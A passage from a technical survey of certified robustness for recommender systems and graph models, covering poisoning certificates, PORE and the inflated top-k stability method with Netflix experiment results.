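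Certified precision and recall may also be lower than necessary, because they average each user's separate worst case, and a single set of fake users may be unable to cause all of these at once. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) addresses this problem for models that classify the nodes of a graph by calculating an upper bound on the total number of nodes a single attack can disrupt. Calculating the exact maximum is too hard for large graphs, so the method solves an easier approximation that still gives a valid bound. Its guarantees were considerably stronger than those of earlier methods.

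Other recent certificates cover some of the changes that PORE leaves out, but not for recommenders. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) allows arbitrary edits to the nodes, links and features of training graphs, and its guarantee has no chance of error from sampling. However, it protects a predicted label, whereas a recommendation list contains many items to protect. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies sequence classifiers by randomly deleting parts of the input, at a rate that depends on the input's length. A similar method might protect a trained sequential recommender against false items in one user's history, but it would not limit the effect of false training data on other users.

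*Robust Federated Recommendation System* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes using gradients to filter out malicious devices during federated training, and supports the method with a formal definition of resilience to devices that behave arbitrarily. This guarantee applies to training and does not establish how many recommended items will stay in the list. No published work seems to report certified intersection sizes for a deep sequential or federated recommender.

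### Returning more items when scores are nearly tied

PORE always returns $N$ items and proves that some will stay. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* instead lets the number of items grow when the data do not clearly separate them. A method that returns at least $k$ items has top-$k$ stability $\delta$ if, for every dataset $D$ of $n$ data points,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left\{|f(D) \cap f(D^{\setminus i})| \ge k\right\} \ge 1 - \delta$$

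where $f(D)$ is the set the method returns and $D^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without point $i$. In other words, for all but a share $\delta$ of the points, removing one leaves a set that has at least $k$ items in common with the original.

The paper's method, inflated top-$k$, keeps the first $k-1$ items and adds every item that a change in the scores within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ could clearly put in place $k$. If only two items compete for the last place, the method returns both when their scores differ by less than $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$. For example, with $k = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, films in 20th and 21st place with scores of 4.503 and 4.499 would both appear, making a list of 21.

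If removing a data point changes the score vector by less than $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean distance, for all but a share $\delta$ of the points, then inflated top-$k$ has top-$k$ stability $\delta$. This is because any two score vectors less than $\varepsilon$ apart produce sets with at least $k$ items in common. The guarantee holds for any data and any number of items, and it does not require gaps between the scores. The method also returns exactly $k$ items whenever any comparable method with the same guarantee could.

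The researchers tested it on 100 samples of 1,000 users from Netflix ratings. They ranked 17,770 films by a slightly adjusted average rating and removed each user in turn. The target was 20 films, with a tolerance of 0.01.

| Measure | Ordinary top 20 | Inflated top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Removals that left fewer than 20 films in common, average | 12.1% | 0.9% |
| The same, in the worst sample | 85.3% | 3.8% |
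| Average Jaccard similarity | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Average number of films returned | 20 | 21.2 |

On average, just over one extra film prevented most of the failures, but the failures were small. Replacing one film out of 20 lowers Jaccard to 0.905. If that happened in 12.1% of removals, the average would be 0.988, which matches the table. The ordinary list therefore usually lost only one film when it changed.

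Deep recommenders are a harder case because retraining can change their scores a great deal and replace most of a user's top ten. Inflated top-$k$ produces stable sets from stable scores, but it does not stabilize the scores themselves. The paper suggests averaging models trained on random samples of the data, which makes bounded scores stable with $\varepsilon^2\delta$ proportional to $1/n$. Halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ at the same $\delta$ would therefore take four times as much data. It is an open question whether a method that needs fewer resources could give the same guarantee.

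The paper also extends the idea to full rankings by returning a set of possible orders. After most single removals, the old and new sets must share at least one complete order. In a simulation that ranked five variables, this method reduced failures from 17.6% to 1.6% and returned 1.76 orders on average. However, the number of orders can grow very quickly. Ten exactly tied songs have 3,628,800 orders. A service could instead show the range of positions each item might hold, and the paper gives a way to limit that range.

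### Worst cases and typical removals

| | PORE | Inflated top-$k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change covered | Adding up to $e$ users | Removing one data point |
| Exceptions | None, whatever the added users do | Up to a share $\delta$ of the points |
| Output | Exactly $N$ items | $k$ items or more |
| Guarantee | At least $r$ items of a chosen set remain | The old and new sets share at least $k$ items |
| Requirement | Votes from models trained on subsets of users | Scores that usually move little when one point is missing |

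The exceptions matter most when someone can choose the change. If each of LastFM's 1,293,103 plays were a data point and $\delta$ were 1%, up to 12,931 individual deletions could still leave fewer than $k$ items in common. A random deletion would have at most a 1% chance of being one of them, but an attacker with access to the records could search for one, much as CASPER searches for the most disruptive interaction.
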